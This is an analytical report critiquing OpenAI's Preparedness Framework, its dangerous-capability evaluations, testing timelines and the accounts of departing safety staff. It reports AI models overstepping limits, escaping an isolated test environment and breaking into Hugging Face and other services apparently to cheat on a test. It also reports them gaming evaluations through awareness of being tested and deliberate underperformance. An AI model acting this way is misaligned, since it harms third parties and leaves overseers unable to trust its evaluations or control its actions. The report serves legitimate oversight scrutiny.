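The omission also affects how the law can be enforced. Stelling and her co-authors note that California can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Releasing a model without the written justification would skip a required step, but if OpenAI wrote a justification for accepting far too much risk, a regulator would have no figure in the framework to compare it with. Outsiders may also be unable to judge the reasoning, because the section that requires the justification does not commit OpenAI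 to publishing it.

OpenAI has since set itself a more demanding goal for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, these documents would become safety cases, the detailed, evidence-based arguments about risk used in other dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and warns that its arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those industries' because new complexities emerge as models become more capable. To show that a training run is safe enough to continue, OpenAI will also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. It could publish its answer in the framework it is developing for these practices.

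## Criticism of the dangerous-capability tests

Judging whether a model's risk is acceptable requires knowing what the model can do. Critics who reviewed OpenAI's published results found that the results often did not support its claim that a model was below a threshold, though the critics rarely showed that the model was above it. The clearest evidence that OpenAI can misjudge its own models came in 2026, when an unreleased model led a break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had underestimated the model.

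### Why a low score can mislead

A high score on a test shows that a model can do something, but a low score shows only that it failed under the testers' conditions. The testers may have written poor instructions, left out a useful tool or let the model give up too early, and a determined user would have months to fix such problems. The reliability of a "below threshold" finding therefore depends on how well the testers elicited the model's capabilities.

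The errors can be very large. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman described a set of hacking tests on which Meta's model had scored 5%. When other researchers repeated the tests with better elicitation, the score rose to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, with one attempt allowed at each task. The score rose to about 0.72 when it was recalculated to allow several attempts. OpenAI also allowed only one attempt on tasks of this kind.

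The number of attempts a model gets can greatly change its score. If a model solves a task one time in ten, its chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. The higher figure is more relevant to hacking, because a hacker can run each attempt and see whether it works. A novice trying to grow a pathogen can't easily pick out one good answer from nine bad ones, so the single-attempt score may be a more accurate measure of the risk in biology.

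Stein-Perlman called his examples "cherry-picked", and the most dramatic ones concern other companies. They show how wrong a weak test can be, but they don't measure the error in OpenAI's results. He also noted that Meta's model turned out not to be dangerous even with a score of 100%, although Meta's reason for thinking so was wrong.

### The biological tests of o1-preview

Luca Righetti, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, proposed a standard for tests meant to rule out a danger. The test must be clearly easier than the real task, and the model must clearly fail it. He applied this standard to o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in September 2024.

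Under version 1 of the framework, OpenAI rated o1-preview "medium" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks because it could help trained experts plan an attack. A "high" rating would have delayed the release until safeguards brought the risk down. OpenAI decided against that rating because, it said, making such weapons "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". It was preparing a laboratory study of this question with Los Alamos National Laboratory but released the model before finishing the study. In the meantime it relied on three multiple-choice tests.

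| Test | Task | o1-preview | GPT-4o | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find what is wrong with a laboratory procedure | 74.5% near-final, 81% final | 57% | About 79%, with Google |
| Gryphon tacit knowledge test | Supply details that published papers leave out | 69.1% near-final | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Cloning Scenarios | Work out the result of a multi-step DNA experiment | 39.4% near-final | 39.4% | 60%, with specialist software |

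On ProtocolQA, o1-preview did about as well as the experts, but OpenAI didn't mention this in its report. Righetti got the expert score from the test's creators. On the Gryphon test, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether a score of 69% was good or bad. Hard multiple-choice tests often contain faulty questions, so even an expert may score well below 100%. Only 74% of the questions in GPQA, a well-known set of difficult science questions, had uncontroversially correct answers.

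Only Cloning Scenarios showed a clear gap between the model and the experts. But the experts had DNA software that the model lacked, and they could break each problem into smaller steps. Righetti thought better tools might close the gap. There is some evidence against this, since the US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview such tools a month later and saw "no clear effect" on this test. Righetti also found it odd that four of the five models OpenAI tested scored exactly 39.4%. No whole number of correct answers on the 41-question test gives that percentage, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or used a different number of questions.

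A model's score working alone may also be a poor measure of how much it helps a person. On an earlier set of long biology questions, novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with both the internet and GPT-4o. OpenAI later reported that GPT-4o alone scored about 0%, though the company may have changed the questions or the marking by then.

Righetti pointed to another troubleshooting test, BioLP-bench, that OpenAI had not reported. Its author found that GPT-4o scored 17% and o1-preview 36%, close to an estimated 38% for experts. That baseline is uncertain because the author could afford only graduate students, whereas ProtocolQA's baseline came from scientists with doctorates. The two tests also gave inconsistent results. GPT-4o scored only slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ProtocolQA but more than twice as high on BioLP-bench, and BioLP-bench's author did not know why.

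Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, adding, "I don't know if OpenAI can tell either." This is a strong objection to OpenAI's reasoning, but it doesn't show that the rating was wrong. The American and British government institutes later tested the full o1 model, and NIST, the US standards agency, reported that it performed largely on par with the comparison models. That result doesn't show whether the rating was wrong either, because any of those models might or might not be able to help a novice.

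Righetti could make these criticisms only because OpenAI had published so much, and he praised it for disclosing more than its competitors. He disclosed that his employer had funded two of the three tests.

### Results without a pass mark

Stein-Perlman found a similar gap in OpenAI's reasoning about o3, a stronger model released in April 2025. OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was close to saturation, the point at which a test is too easy to distinguish between strong models. On the other three, o3 matched or clearly beat human experts.

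OpenAI nevertheless placed o3 below High, while warning that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices make known biological weapons. It didn't explain why o3 fell short of High or what test result would have led to that rating. Version 2 of the framework requires OpenAI to set indicative scores in advance, so it should have had some to publish.

OpenAI gave two reasons for its cybersecurity rating. The first was that its models did not succeed often enough at professional-level "capture the flag" exercises, in which players hack a system to find a hidden piece of text. But Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent, had solved 70% of them without using the internet, and OpenAI did not say what percentage would be enough. The second reason was that the models could not get through realistic simulated networks unless testers gave them the solution code. This is better evidence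 because the task is closer to a real attack, and Stein-Perlman quoted it without rebutting it.

Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic and Google DeepMind did no better. Google DeepMind, for example, published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. He asked all three companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thought "should be easy". Righetti and his co-authors argued in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) that publishing such details lets outsiders examine the methods and help improve a science that is still young.

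A company can also add safeguards to a model instead of trying to prove that it is safe without them. Around the time of Stein-Perlman's review, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against weapons misuse. Anthropic called this a "precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*). OpenAI took the same approach to Astra's cyber capabilities in August 2026. The company may spend money on safeguards that a model doesn't need, and honest users may face more refusals, but a flawed test is less likely to let a dangerous model through.

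### Testing fine-tuned models

When OpenAI published version 2 of the framework, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that OpenAI had dropped its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on selected material, which can make it better at a particular kind of task. Adler accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", Fortune (2025) reported. He also wrote that he was "overall happy" with the update, which he said had probably taken a lot of work and "wasn't strictly required".

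The framework's two versions largely support Adler. In version 1 (2023), OpenAI promised to test models that it had fine-tuned for the misuse in question, with no safeguards in place. In version 2, testers use a variant that almost never refuses, and they adjust their methods to the access that attackers are likely to have. Version 2 gives fine-tuning as an example of what to do if OpenAI is going to release a model's weights, which would let anyone train it further. The promise therefore still applies to open-weight models, an exception that the short version of Adler's charge leaves out.

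The change matters because a variant that never refuses shows what the model already knows, while training it on specialist biology might also teach it something new. If OpenAI keeps the weights and customers can't train the model, an attacker would have to steal the weights before fine-tuning it, so skipping the fine-tuning test is easier to defend. But OpenAI had also let customers fine-tune some of its models without giving them the weights. The general rule about matching tests to attackers' access should cover this case, though version 2 is much less explicit about it than version 1 was.

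OpenAI may not have fully kept the original promise. The Decoder, a technology news site, noted that in its safety report on o3-mini, OpenAI mentioned only that the older GPT-4o could solve one biological task after fine-tuning. OpenAI gave no such result for o3-mini or other newer models. It replied that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning and that it followed best practice. Adler may therefore have noticed OpenAI changing its text to match what it was already doing.

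OpenAI did carry out this kind of test in August 2025, when it released the weights of gpt-oss-120b. It fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that even this version did not reach High. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was less certain. In *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results*, he put the chance that the model would in retrospect count as High at perhaps 25%, and the chance for o3 at 35%. He guessed that the release would cause about 2,000 deaths from bioterrorism in expectation, but thought it would save more lives than it took in the longer term.

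### The dispute over testing time

Good elicitation takes time, and in April 2025, days before version 2 appeared, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for it. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarised the report, evaluators had days to test a new model, and sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called the change "reckless" and thought OpenAI should be growing more cautious as its models improved.

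Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness (TechBriefly, 2025). OpenAI attributed much of the time saved to automated testing.

Automation is a reasonable explanation for part of the difference in testing time. Some of the six months spent on GPT-4 presumably went into designing tests that OpenAI could later reuse, and a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. But automation mainly speeds up existing tests. It helps less with finding new ways to use a model, which often produce the largest gains in performance. Righetti gave the example of a Google security team that built a complex set of debugging tools around GPT-4 Turbo several months after its release. The model's scores on a benchmark of cyberattack tasks rose from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task. A week of automated tests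 before release would probably have missed this improvement.

The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model still in training, rather than the version it released. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. Even a small difference between versions can matter. o1-preview's ProtocolQA score rose by 6.5 percentage points between the near-final and final versions, from just below the experts' score to just above it.

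Further evidence of time pressure emerged in September 2026. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduced the opening of a New York Times investigation. The investigation reported that two employees had emailed executives to warn that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

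The reporters had seen messages in which the employees gave the warning, so this account is better documented than an anonymous complaint. It suggests that the release schedule affected how OpenAI ran its tests. However, the warning was about supervising models during the tests, so it doesn't show that the scores were too low.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI reduced the usual safeguards on several models to test their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to cheat on the test. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that they also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* attributed most of the activity to an internal research model about as large as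 GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's strongest public model at the time. Sol was also involved.

The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained why nobody had been monitoring the internal model by telling reporters, "For AI, you should expect the unexpected." In August he said OpenAI wanted to be "extremely confident" that it understood the range of its models' capabilities and could measure them.

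The incident is compatible with OpenAI's published test results, although it looks at first like a refutation of them. Shortly before it, OpenAI reported in the system card for GPT-5.6 that Sol could find software flaws and build parts of an attack, but could not carry out whole attacks on hardened targets without human help. That finding was a reason for not rating Sol Critical, and the system card did not cover the internal model. OpenAI had already rated Sol High, and the break-in fits fairly well with that level's standard of automated attacks on reasonably well-defended targets.

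OpenAI's mistake therefore concerned the internal model and the precautions around it more than Sol's rating. Under version 2, OpenAI assesses models mainly to decide whether to release them, but here an unreleased model caused the harm during the tests meant to measure its capabilities.

Outsiders already had evidence that such an attack was possible. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026), published a day after OpenAI disclosed the breach, lists several independent tests. The UK AI Security Institute had found that Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, which would take human experts several working days. The institute had also described a model that tried to get into the testing system itself after it was accidentally given an impossible hacking task.

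*Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, shows how a low average score can hide a dangerous ability. Sol solved only 19 of the 197 challenges in Irregular's hardest set, just under 10%. Yet it also found and exploited serious, previously unknown flaws in several real systems, including mobile operating systems and databases. An attacker may need only one such success. Irregular agreed with OpenAI that Sol still had clear limitations against hardened targets.

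OpenAI also had signs of how the models might behave. In the same system card, it had reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than its predecessor to go beyond what a user intended in coding tasks. These warnings look clearer in hindsight, and Epoch AI accepted that the exact details would have been hard to predict. But OpenAI did not need to foresee the details to monitor a powerful hacking model while testing it.

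OpenAI itself had warned when it previewed Sol that benchmark thresholds "cannot capture every way a model may be used". It cited this uncertainty as a reason for stronger safeguards on the public version. After the incident, OpenAI ran retrospective tests and reported in *Path to Astra* that it had concluded those safeguards would have prevented the breach. If so, Hugging Face was less protected from OpenAI's own tests than customers were from Sol.

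The better elicitation that critics demand also makes the tests more dangerous, since testers have to turn off refusals and supply powerful tools to see the most a model can do. They can still isolate the model and monitor it, because neither precaution lowers its score, and OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for such tests.

### Models that recognise tests

Better tools and more time won't help if a model can detect that it is being tested and changes its behavior. Tests of its conduct would be too reassuring if it behaved well only when it expected scrutiny, as would tests of its capabilities if it did badly on purpose.

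OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reports that Astra sometimes showed awareness that it was being evaluated. In its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, Astra also reasoned about how it would be graded or rewarded, which OpenAI calls "verbalized metagaming". Astra could also deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to. Together, these findings weaken the case for taking a low score at face value.

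It also affects one of OpenAI's most impressive results, that Astra never took the bait in a test that closely copied the conditions behind the Hugging Face incident. The newsletter Transformer was skeptical of the emphasis OpenAI placed on this "seemingly perfect score". Six days after releasing the model, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the test related to Astra's training. It added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings", and that readers should consider the evidence of evaluation awareness.

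Awareness of tests matters less for Astra's cyber rating, because OpenAI had already placed it at Critical, the highest level. It matters more when OpenAI relies on low scores to place a model below a threshold. Counting how often a model writes about its graders will understate the problem. As Forlini noted, research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that a model's chain of thought doesn't always reflect its real goals. Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions in the chain of thought, but a model could still recognise a test without writing that down.

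## What departing safety staff reported

A test result showing low risk is less reassuring if OpenAI rushed the testers, and usually only insiders know whether it did. Many former employees have said that the company put launches ahead of safety, but few have described how the Preparedness Framework worked in practice. The best-documented account concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI tested in one week in the spring of 2024. The staff who complained about that week had still expected the model to pass.

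### A week to test GPT-4o

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply the framework to a new model. In July 2024 the Washington Post published an account of the tests, which the Sun Journal reprinted. Three people familiar with the matter, who stayed anonymous because they feared retaliation, told the Post that some of the safety team felt pressure to speed through the tests to meet the May launch date that OpenAI's leaders had set. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said.

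A representative of the preparedness team, which was responsible for the tests, defended them, also anonymously. He described the preparations as follows:

1. In April, seeing that time would be short, he agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
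2. A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so that it could start as soon as it had the model. It booked human evaluators in different cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars.
3. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have limited time to analyze the results.
4. The team then carried out the tests within one week.

The representative thought a week had been enough and said top executives fully supported the team. But he conceded the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was "not the best way to do it". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features while its safety work continued. Held also said the company had committed to allowing more time in future. Nine months later, the Financial Times reported that some testers of newer models were getting less than a week.

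The two sides agree on the main facts but disagree on whether a week was enough. Version 1 of the framework set no minimum testing time, so the short week did not itself break the rules. But it weakened the review that followed, because hurried advisers are less likely to notice a badly designed test or an odd result.

The fallback plan is the best point in OpenAI's favor. With it, an alarming result would not have cancelled the launch, so staff had less reason to dismiss one. But the plan could only help if the tests could reveal a problem within the week.

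OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reported the ratings on 8 August, almost three months after the launch. It rated the model medium for persuasion, by a narrow margin, and low in the other three categories. Version 1 allowed the release of models rated medium, and GPT-4o was still well short of high. The episode is good evidence that a launch date constrained the tests, but it gives no reason to think that GPT-4o crossed a threshold that barred release.

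Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in London, told the Post that outsiders have "no meaningful assurances" that companies follow their internal policies faithfully. In this case, employees who talked to reporters revealed how little time the testers had.

### Who worked under the framework

Seven of the best-known critics left OpenAI within a year of version 1's publication in December 2023. None of them worked under version 2.

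| Person | Work at OpenAI | Departure | Time under the framework | Main subject of criticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| William Saunders | Research engineer, Superalignment team | February 2024 | About 2 months | Rushed safety work, security |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Researcher, Superalignment team | April 2024, dismissed | About 4 months | Security |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance researcher | April 2024 | About 4 months | Readiness for AGI, loss of safety staff |
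| Jan Leike | Co-leader, Superalignment team | May 2024 | About 5 months | Priorities, computing power |
| Miles Brundage | Senior adviser on AGI readiness | October 2024 | About 10 months | Readiness of companies and governments |
| Steven Adler | Safety researcher, including on dangerous-capability tests | November 2024, announced in January 2025 | About 11 months | The race between companies, later the framework's text |
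| Rosie Campbell | Policy researcher | November 2024 | About 11 months | Culture, loss of colleagues |
| David Robinson | Led the writing of launch safety reports | October 2026 | Both versions | Learning by trial and error |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni | Two safety researchers and a program manager | About 1 October 2026, dismissed | Version 2 | Work with outsiders, monitoring of models |

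OpenAI formed the Superalignment team in July 2023 to work on how to control AI systems that are smarter than people.

### Launches, resources and security

Leike made the most widely quoted charge when he resigned, days after GPT-4o launched. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", which Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported the same day in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. He led OpenAI's alignment work, so he knew firsthand how much support his team received.

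Leike also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. OpenAI had publicly pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to that work, spread over four years. Sources in Fortune's *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024) said the company never delivered it. Because the pledge covered four years, a shortfall after ten months did not yet prove that OpenAI had broken it, but the company dissolved the team almost as soon as its leaders left.

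Leike's statements support the conclusion that safety had lost priority at OpenAI, but in them he did not name a test that the preparedness team had skipped or a threshold that the company had ignored. Lawfare went further and inferred that OpenAI was "no longer taking catastrophic AI risk seriously". Altman publicly agreed with Leike that the company had more to do.

In a podcast interview that the Post quoted, Saunders said that safety work had repeatedly been "rushed and not very solid" so that a product could ship on schedule. This closely matches the account of GPT-4o, but he had resigned three months before that model launched. If he was describing what he had seen himself, he meant earlier products, which suggests that OpenAI had also rushed safety work before GPT-4o. His remark is weaker evidence about the framework, which was only two months old when he left.

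Saunders and Aschenbrenner both criticized OpenAI's security. In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024, Saunders said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed access controls and stolen the company's most advanced models. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written an internal memo about OpenAI's poor protection against theft by foreign governments, and had shared it with board members after a serious security incident.

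OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner for what it called a leak. He said he had shown three outside researchers a safety planning document, with the sensitive parts removed, to get their comments. OpenAI denied firing him for raising concerns.

If the two men were right, OpenAI's security was seriously weak but probably did not breach the framework. Version 1 required stronger security for models that scored high before safeguards, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model that way. Their claims matter more for later models, since safeguards against misuse do little if someone can steal the model and remove them.

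Kokotajlo resigned because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. In August, he told Fortune (2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on AGI safety remained. He said the departures were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". He had left four months earlier, so he presumably learned of the latest departures from others. Losing nearly half of these specialists would seriously hurt the company, though the figure does not show how many of them worked on the framework's tests.

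Kokotajlo also told the New York Times that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without approval from a safety board it ran jointly with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it. The incident predates the framework and was mainly Microsoft's doing, but Microsoft's reversal makes Kokotajlo more credible.

Others commented on relations inside the company or on the industry as a whole. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher who announced her departure in May 2024, suggested that OpenAI was sowing divisions among its teams, according to Fortune (2024). Brundage wrote when he left that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. He did not think OpenAI's leaders would find that controversial. Campbell, who had worked with him, wrote that the changes of the past year and the loss of so many colleagues had unsettled her.

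Adler called the race to AGI a very risky gamble. This too was a judgment about the industry, but he had worked on dangerous-capability tests, so he was better placed than most of the others to assess the framework. He later raised an objection about fine-tuned models that was specific enough for outsiders to check against the framework's text.

### The agreements that kept people silent

Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had a strong financial reason not to criticize it. That month the news site Vox reported that the company had been asking them to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticize OpenAI or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

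Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause, which he had not known about. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power to take equity back. OpenAI removed the clause from its exit papers and told former employees that it would not enforce the old agreements.

On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo and Saunders signed it by name, and six of the OpenAI signatories stayed anonymous. They argued that AI companies know much more than outsiders about the dangers of their models but have little obligation to share it. Ordinary whistleblower laws don't solve this, in their view, because those laws focus on illegal acts and many of the risks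 were not yet regulated. In the letter, which VentureBeat reprinted in full, they asked companies to commit to four principles:

- Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity that people had earned.
- Staff would have an anonymous way to take such concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent expert organisation.
- Staff could also raise these concerns in public, provided they protected trade secrets.
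- Companies would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

The last principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because an employee could decide that the other routes had failed and then publish details that help attackers. To limit this danger, the signatories wanted people to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, to use it first.

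The New York Times described the signatories as exposing "a culture of recklessness and secrecy", and *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, repeated the phrase. The letter itself is more restrained. The signatories ask for better ways to report problems and do not accuse OpenAI of breaking its framework.

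Many former employees spoke out in the summer of 2024 partly because OpenAI had just released them from the terms of the old agreements, so the increase in complaints is not by itself evidence that safety work had suddenly become worse.

### The witnesses of 2026

Robinson is unusually well placed to judge the framework because he worked at OpenAI throughout the framework's existence. He resigned after three and a half years and published his reasons in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, called him the company's former safety lead. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, more exactly described him as leading transparency work on the safety team. He wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who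 led 12 launch reports quits* (2026).

Robinson objected mainly to the way OpenAI learns by trial and error. He wrote that the company had thrived this way, but that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He thought the failures were growing as the models became more capable, and gave the Hugging Face breach as an example.

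Trial and error can be reasonable for problems that a company can usually fix after release, such as a chatbot's wrong answers, because real users find faults that testers miss. In early 2023 a Microsoft vice president, Yusuf Mehdi, defended public testing by saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." Robinson's criticism is strongest for the severe harms that the Preparedness Framework covers, where even one failure would be too many. OpenAI already concedes this point in version 2, which requires safeguards before a High model's release.

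Robinson wanted AI companies to be run more like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. The News International reported that he did not think new laws would be enough, although Chen's headline presents his view as a call for regulation. He described his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", but thought that rushing from launch to launch left them too little time to be careful. If he is right, a better-written framework would not help unless OpenAI also slowed down.

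OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. Constantin reported that in the same week OpenAI cancelled the launch of a new Astra model that had failed its safety tests. The cancellation is good evidence that tests could stop a launch by the autumn of 2026, though it came after the breach and while the public was watching closely.

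OpenAI had dismissed Korbak, Wang and Balesni a few days earlier. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside organisation that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The three gave their account in an open letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and another advisory council.

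As Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported, the parties gave different reasons for the dismissals:

- **OpenAI** said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information" and that it had found a pattern of misconduct. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or the investigation, and it did not publish the details.
- **Korbak** said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
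- **Wang** said OpenAI's reason was that she had opened an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked for its removal, and reported the accidental click within minutes.

Balesni said in the letter that he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them outside the company, and had kept his managers informed. All three denied leaking to The Information, a technology publication that had reported on Astra's design.

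These accounts may conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI could have approved of Korbak talking to METR but objected to what he shared. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that the company was still developing its policies during the investigation, so Korbak may have broken a rule he did not know existed. Outsiders cannot settle this without seeing the rules and the messages.

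ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that the fired researchers had accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. Their letter makes the narrower charge that abrupt dismissals under unclear rules frighten the remaining staff. It also warns that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor, which OpenAI had acknowledged about Astra. The researchers did not claim that OpenAI had violated the Preparedness Framework.

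They also praised the company. They wrote that until their dismissal, staff "could raise safety concerns and disagree openly", and they counted the Hugging Face investigation among their proudest achievements. OpenAI had just fired them, so they had little reason to flatter it, and their account is good evidence that employees could object internally. It does not show that executives listened, and the New York Times reported that executives pressed ahead when two employees warned them about unmonitored tests.

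Some former employees have warned about AI in general more than about OpenAI. The News International reported that Geoffrey Irving, who once worked at OpenAI, put the chance of human extinction from smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. His forecast does not describe how the company applies its framework.

### Agreement between the witnesses

The best-supported claim is that launch dates put pressure on safety work. Saunders, Leike and the anonymous GPT-4o staff made it in 2024, testers made it to the Financial Times in 2025, and Robinson made it in 2026. They had different jobs and worked on different models. The preparedness representative, who was defending the company, also admitted that the GPT-4o schedule was too tight.

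On other subjects, there is less independent evidence than one would expect from the number of critics. Saunders, Aschenbrenner and Leike came from the same team, Brundage and Campbell had worked together, and Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote a joint letter.

People who leave unhappy are more likely to speak out than those who leave satisfied. But others at OpenAI were also concerned. Korbak and his co-authors noted that 394 OpenAI employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the July 2026 open letter on slowing automated AI development, though the letter was about the industry's speed, not the framework. The critics' personal interests could make their accounts either less or more credible. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, soon after leaving, while Kokotajlo was prepared to give up a fortune to speak freely.

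Confidentiality may explain why so much of the testimony is general. OpenAI lifted its ban on criticism by former employees, but they must still protect confidential information. A former tester can therefore more easily say that the work was rushed than publish the results that would prove it. Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected safety staff from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. They don't have the same protection if they go to the press, so a regulator could learn of a breach long before the public does.

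## The dispute over the 2025 safety statement and GPT-2

In March 2025 Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI and left the previous October, accused the company of misdescribing how it had released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Outsiders can check this complaint because OpenAI documented the release publicly. The record mostly supports him, though he made the release sound more orderly than it was. He worried more that OpenAI would now demand too much evidence of danger before delaying a model, which old documents can't confirm or rule out.

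### OpenAI's change of view

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described a change in the company's view of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. The company had once expected a sudden jump from systems that solve "toy problems" to systems that transform the world. It now expected AI systems to become more useful step by step, with the first AGI as one step among many.

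OpenAI argued that the right approach to safety depends on whether AGI arrives suddenly or gradually. If it arrives suddenly, OpenAI said, a company can only practice for it by treating today's weaker models as more dangerous than they look. OpenAI gave its handling of GPT-2 as an example of this "outsized caution". If progress is gradual, the company can learn how to make the next model safe by watching how people use the current one. OpenAI calls this iterative deployment and concluded that in a gradual world "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

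OpenAI also wrote that "the best time to act is before risks fully materialize", and that a future model's risks might become unacceptable even given its benefits. In that case, the company might limit the model to trusted users, or keep the model private and release tools that the model had developed. OpenAI cited the Preparedness Framework, then still in version 1, as its guide to "hard tradeoffs".

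### Brundage's objection

Brundage praised most of the statement but objected to the passage on GPT-2. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he called the 2019 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment and said it had foreshadowed that approach. OpenAI had released the model in steps, sharing what it learned at each one, and many security experts had thanked the company for its caution. Brundage wrote that "none of it" had depended on expecting AGI to arrive suddenly.

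He thought the new account would affect later decisions. "It feels as if there is a burden of proof being set up," he wrote, in which concerns count as alarmist and acting on them requires overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. Without such evidence, the company would "just keep shipping". He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". He added that if he still worked at OpenAI, he would be asking what the company hoped to achieve by "pooh-poohing caution in such a lopsided way".

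Brundage co-wrote OpenAI's original GPT-2 announcement, so he knew how the company had made the decision, but he was also defending his own work.

His reading goes somewhat beyond what OpenAI wrote. The company did not call its caution in 2019 a mistake, and it promised to act before risks materialize, which is the opposite of waiting for imminent danger. But that promise mainly concerns developing safeguards early, and OpenAI did not say how much doubt would be enough to delay a release. It also tied its caution over GPT-2 to a view it had abandoned, so readers could easily conclude that such caution was out of date.

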